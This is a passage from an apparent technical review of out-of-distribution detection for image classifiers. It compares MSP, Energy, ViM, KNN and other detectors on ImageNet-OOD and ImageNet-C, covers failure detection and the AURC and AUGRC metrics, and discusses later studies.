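ImageNet-OOD also draws on ImageNet-21K, because its makers collected all the classes in the same way. This keeps differences in style small. Yang and colleagues narrowed the classes down in five steps:

1. They removed the 1,000 known classes and every broader or narrower class in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings behind ImageNet. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes "ice cream".
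2. They removed living things, because WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories. "Herbivore" includes cattle, for example, but WordNet does not link the two.
3. They compared the remaining classes with known ones by eye. Checking all 5,074 candidates against 1,000 known classes would have taken over five million comparisons, so they looked only at classes that share a direct parent in WordNet. This left 13,831 pairs, from which they selected 1,000 new classes.
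4. They removed classes that a classifier might treat as part of a broader known category. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned "animal", which makes it unclear whether a cat is new.
5. They inspected the 1,000 images most similar to ImageNet's validation images. "Aqualung" went at this stage, because nearly all its pictures show scuba divers, a known class.

The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, including anvils, sushi and treadmills. The second step was incomplete, since the published list still includes a few classes of people, such as "nurse" and "astronaut". It also introduced a new bias, because many of the known images show animals and almost none of the new ones do. A detector could therefore score higher by treating anything that resembles an animal as familiar.

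### Corrupted images against new classes

Yang and colleagues tested the detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and the table gives the average AUROC. In the first column of results, a detector must accept ImageNet-C images and flag ImageNet-OOD images. In the other two columns, it must accept clean ImageNet photographs.

| Detector | What it uses | ImageNet-C against ImageNet-OOD | Clean images against ImageNet-OOD | Clean images against OpenImage-O |
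|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probability of the top class | 55.5% | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| Max-Cosine | Angle between the image's features and a class's weights | 55.4% | 80.7% | 85.8% |
| Max-Logit | Largest raw score | 52.3% | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| Energy | All raw scores combined | 51.5% | 79.9% | 87.6% |
| ASH-B | Raw scores after removing weak internal signals | 51.5% | 79.5% | 90.1% |
| ViM | Raw scores and unusual directions in the features | 46.4% | 79.8% | 88.9% |
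| Mahalanobis | Distance to the average features of each class | 43.6% | 64.8% | 76.0% |
| ReAct | Raw scores after capping strong internal signals | 41.4% | 63.4% | 82.7% |
| KNN | Distance to the nearest training images | 39.7% | 59.3% | 76.0% |

An AUROC below 50% means a detector puts more pairs in the wrong order than in the right one. When KNN compares a photograph of a known class with an ordinary photograph of a new one, it scores the known class as more familiar 59.3% of the time if the known image is clean, but only 39.7% of the time if it is corrupted. Reversing the scores would raise the result on corrupted images to 60.3% but lower the result on clean images to 40.7%. KNN therefore tends to score clean known images as the most familiar, new classes as less familiar and corrupted known images as the least familiar.

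Every detector scored below 50% when the images it was supposed to accept were the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R or the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. MSP scored highest on both, at 48.0% and 46.4%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that newer detectors are more sensitive than MSP to changes in appearance, which is true of those that do well on clean images. Replacing clean images with corrupted ones lowered MSP's AUROC by 24 points, compared with about 28 for Energy, Max-Logit and ASH-B, and 33 for ViM. KNN, Mahalanobis and ReAct lost slightly less than MSP, but they already performed poorly on clean images.

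The way these scores work may explain part of the difference. Energy combines a network's raw scores $z_k$ as follows:

$$\text{Energy score} = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

MSP depends only on the differences between the raw class scores, so with two classes, scores of 10 and 8 give the same MSP as scores of 2 and 0, about 88%. The energy score is about 10.1 for the first pair and 2.1 for the second. A corruption that weakens all the network's responses can therefore lower the energy score without affecting MSP.

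In one example, Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the ostrich in a photograph. The classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, and MSP ranked the zoomed image above 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images. With the energy score, the share of those images ranked below it fell from 99% to 84%. With ViM and ReAct, the share fell to about 61%.

The ImageNet-OOD paper also compared renditions of ImageNet classes with images of new classes at similar distances from ImageNet. A separate network, trained without labels on other photographs, measured each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet photograph. Energy, ViM and ReAct detected the renditions more easily, while MSP showed no clear difference. The comparison assumes that this network gives style and content equal weight, which is hard to verify.

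### Small gains on clean images

When the images to be accepted are clean, Max-Cosine has the largest gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD in the table, at 0.9 points. (The paper's text gives 0.7 as the largest gain, which is the figure for Max-Logit.) In a separate test on a single ResNet-50, the older detector ODIN beat MSP by 1.2 points.

The same detectors led MSP by much more on OpenImage-O, ASH-B by 5.5 points and ViM by 4.3. To find out why, Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which each detector disagreed most with MSP. ViM tended to flag pictures that look like textures, and ASH-B flagged pictures containing text. Such pictures seem to be more common in OpenImage-O than in ImageNet-OOD, so some of the apparent progress at finding new classes probably came from recognising texture-like pictures or text.

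### Detectors on untrained networks

Yang and colleagues also tested seven of the detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has not learned any distribution, so they argued that no image should count as more in-distribution than any other. A detector using such a network should then have an AUROC of about 50% when separating clean ImageNet photographs from any other images.

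The detectors scored about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they rated blurred ImageNet-C images as less familiar than clean photographs and noisy images as more familiar. This is probably because even random filters respond to fine detail, which blur removes and noise adds. Untrained Wide ResNets and DenseNets gave similar results, except when ViM was used on the DenseNets.

This shows that sharpness and noise can affect a detector's score even if the network has learned nothing, but not how strong the effect is after training. Yang and colleagues also used only the most severe corruptions, so milder blur and noise may have little effect. The argument is weaker for ViM because, even on an untrained network, it compares new images with statistics from the training images.

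### Flagging wrong answers

The results look very different if the goal is failure detection, where a detector should flag a corrupted image only if the classifier mislabels it. Suppose the classifier labels one foggy dog correctly with an MSP of 0.8, labels another incorrectly with 0.3, and gives an object from a new class 0.5. In a test of new classes, the detector should accept both dogs, but only one of them scores above the new object, so its AUROC is 50%. In a test of failures, it should accept only the first dog, which has the highest score, so its AUROC is 100%.

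The next table shows the failure-detection results on ImageNet-C. A detector should also flag images from ImageNet-OOD, because the classifier can't label them correctly. The last two columns give the share of correctly labelled images that a detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 75% of ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | Failure detection (AUROC) | Right answers flagged, clean images | Right answers flagged, ImageNet-C |
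|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.8% | 18% | 54% |
| Max-Logit | 76.9% | 18% | 66% |
| Energy | 75.5% | 19% | 67% |
| Max-Cosine | 73.5% | – | – |
| ViM | 70.7% | 22% | 85% |
| ASH-B | 67.7% | – | – |
| ReAct | 60.2% | 27% | 74% |
| Mahalanobis | 57.1% | 59% | 92% |
| KNN | 51.9% | 58% | 92% |

MSP outperforms every other detector, and its AUROC is 25 points higher on ImageNet-C than in the test of new classes. Many of its apparent errors in that test were low scores for images that the classifier had mislabelled. Still, a threshold set to catch three quarters of new-class images would reject over half of the correct predictions on corrupted images. ViM, Mahalanobis and KNN flagged these correct predictions more often than they flagged new classes.

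MSP also leads on clean photographs, with 86.9% against 84.1% for Max-Logit, although Max-Logit is slightly better at finding new classes. To explain this, Yang and colleagues split the known images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The overall AUROC is the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by group size, as with the full-spectrum pool.

MSP scores 86.9% and Max-Logit 86.3% at separating images the classifier labels correctly from images of new classes. For images it labels wrongly, the scores are 54.7% and 61.8%. At the classifier's accuracy of 76%, the combined scores are about 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for Max-Logit. Max-Logit's whole advantage comes from accepting more of the images that the classifier gets wrong. This makes it better at finding new classes, since a mislabelled dog still belongs to a known class, but worse at catching the classifier's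 errors.

### An earlier comparison across many kinds of failure

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, had already found that MSP was hard to beat. They objected that many researchers present OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes but test whether it can recognize images from another dataset. They trained classifiers on six datasets, including photographs from wildlife cameras and microscope images of tissue, and tested them on ordinary images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, corrupted images and new classes. For the corrupted images, they applied the 15 corruptions at all five severities to small CIFAR pictures rather than using ImageNet-C.

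Their measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). A system accepts its most confident answers first and gradually lowers the threshold until it accepts everything. AURC is the average error rate among the accepted answers along the way:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{P}(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted})\; d(\text{share accepted})$$

Lower scores are better. Unlike AUROC, this score also improves when a method makes the classifier more accurate. The table shows some results, multiplied by 1,000, for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. For the two columns of new classes, Jaeger and colleagues left out images from known classes that the classifier had mislabelled.

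| Classifier and score | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | New classes from CIFAR-10 | New classes from TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MSP | 289 | 312 | 321 |
| Convolutional network, MSP averaged over dropout runs | 269 | 311 | 318 |
| Convolutional network, Max-Logit | 312 | 318 | 270 |
| Vision transformer, MSP | 69 | 238 | 255 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 83 | 219 | 222 |

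MSP, with or without dropout, was best or close to best on ordinary images and on every kind of shift except new classes. On the new classes from TinyImageNet, Max-Logit and Mahalanobis were clearly better. Whether MSP is the better choice overall therefore depends on how often a system receives images from new classes compared with difficult images of known ones.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. A confident network often produces probabilities so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1, and MSP then cannot rank those images. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised MSP's AUROC from 86% to 95% for separating right answers from wrong ones. Studies that don't make this switch may exaggerate the advantage of newer detectors.

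### A flaw in the measure

Several of the same researchers later criticised AURC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which showed that the metric gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes. Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of images rather than by the number accepted.

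| Confidence rank of the wrong answer | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth (least confident) | 6% | 6% |
| Third | 15% | 13% |
| Second | 27% | 19% |
| First (most confident) | 52% | 25% |

Each step that a mistake moves up the ranking worsens AUGRC by the same amount, whereas the last step alone worsens AURC by 25 points. Some of the confident mistakes that Traub and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 were images with ambiguous or incorrect labels, so errors in the dataset can worsen a method's AURC. When they rescored the 2022 comparison with AUGRC, the three best methods changed on five of the six datasets. Small differences in AURC are therefore not a good reason to prefer one method.

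The broader finding holds when the measure changes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores using both measures. MSP and similar probability-based scores were best at detecting mistakes on ordinary images, while other kinds of score were best at detecting images from new classes. The main comparison used only small images and no corruptions.

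### Finding new classes as a goal of its own

Yang and colleagues argue that detecting new classes is still worthwhile, even though MSP does best at failure detection. A system that keeps learning has to identify images of things it has no label for, so that someone can collect more examples. A biologist looking for unrecorded species in wildlife photographs, for instance, has no use for an alert about a blurred deer, whether or not the classifier labeled it correctly. Lu and colleagues also treat new-class detection and failure detection as separate tasks in their survey.

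Jaeger and colleagues' objection doesn't rule this out, because it applies to research whose stated aim is to catch a classifier's mistakes. They accept that some problems are about finding outliers. The two positions are compatible if researchers test each detector for its stated purpose.

Which detector looks better can depend on its purpose. *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports that GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of a network, separates known images from OOD images with an AUROC of 89.7%, whether or not the classifier labelled the known images correctly. The study presents this as a strength. But GRAM's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions on known classes is 50.0%, which is no better than chance. MSP scores 84.8% on that task, but its AUROC for OOD detection falls from 90.7% when the known images are labelled correctly to 67.7% when they are mislabelled.

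*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats corrupted images as ones a detector should flag, whatever their label, and reports that a detector tuned on new classes also works on ImageNet-C and other shifted images. The ImageNet-OOD results suggest that this is because many detectors built for new classes also respond to corruption.

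### Whether newer detectors really add so little

Later results cast some doubt on the claim that newer detectors hardly improve on MSP at finding new classes. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, MSP ranked low among 21 detectors, and SCALE ranked first. However, the eight test collections include handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. A detector can do well on them by responding to style, so the ranking doesn't contradict the results on ImageNet-OOD. Rankings in the study also depended heavily on how the network was trained, so results from Yang and colleagues' 13 networks may not apply to networks trained differently.

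Results in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) only partly fit the pattern. On one ImageNet classifier, Max-Logit beat MSP by more than three points on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, but by only 0.7 on SSB-hard, which, like ImageNet-OOD, comes from ImageNet-21K. A version of GEN, another score computed from the classifier's output, beat MSP by 3.8 points even on SSB-hard. No detector in the ImageNet-OOD comparison had a lead that large.

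Yang and colleagues may also have tested a weaker form of Mahalanobis. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that a version that first scales all feature vectors to the same length performed best in 34% of their ImageNet comparisons, compared with 6% for the plain version.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* agrees that MSP remains competitive but doubts that any such detector can be reliable. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. In one experiment, a network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it did not have to distinguish cats from dogs, and Mahalanobis detected dogs with an AUROC of only 54%. A classifier can also be uncertain about in-distribution images. An ImageNet photograph that shows several known objects has more than one correct label, and MSP and similar scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD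 with an AUROC of only about 60%.

The paper then tried to estimate the best result any detector could achieve. It trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, using a network's features and labelled examples of both. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, the AUROC was more than five points below perfect. The paper calls this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a more flexible classifier or one that also used earlier layers might do better. Real detectors, which have no examples of the new classes to learn from, fell well short of this result.

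As a possible remedy, the paper tested training a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 to give low-confidence predictions on a set of unrelated images from other classes. This improved detection on most collections of new classes, but it lowered accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed.
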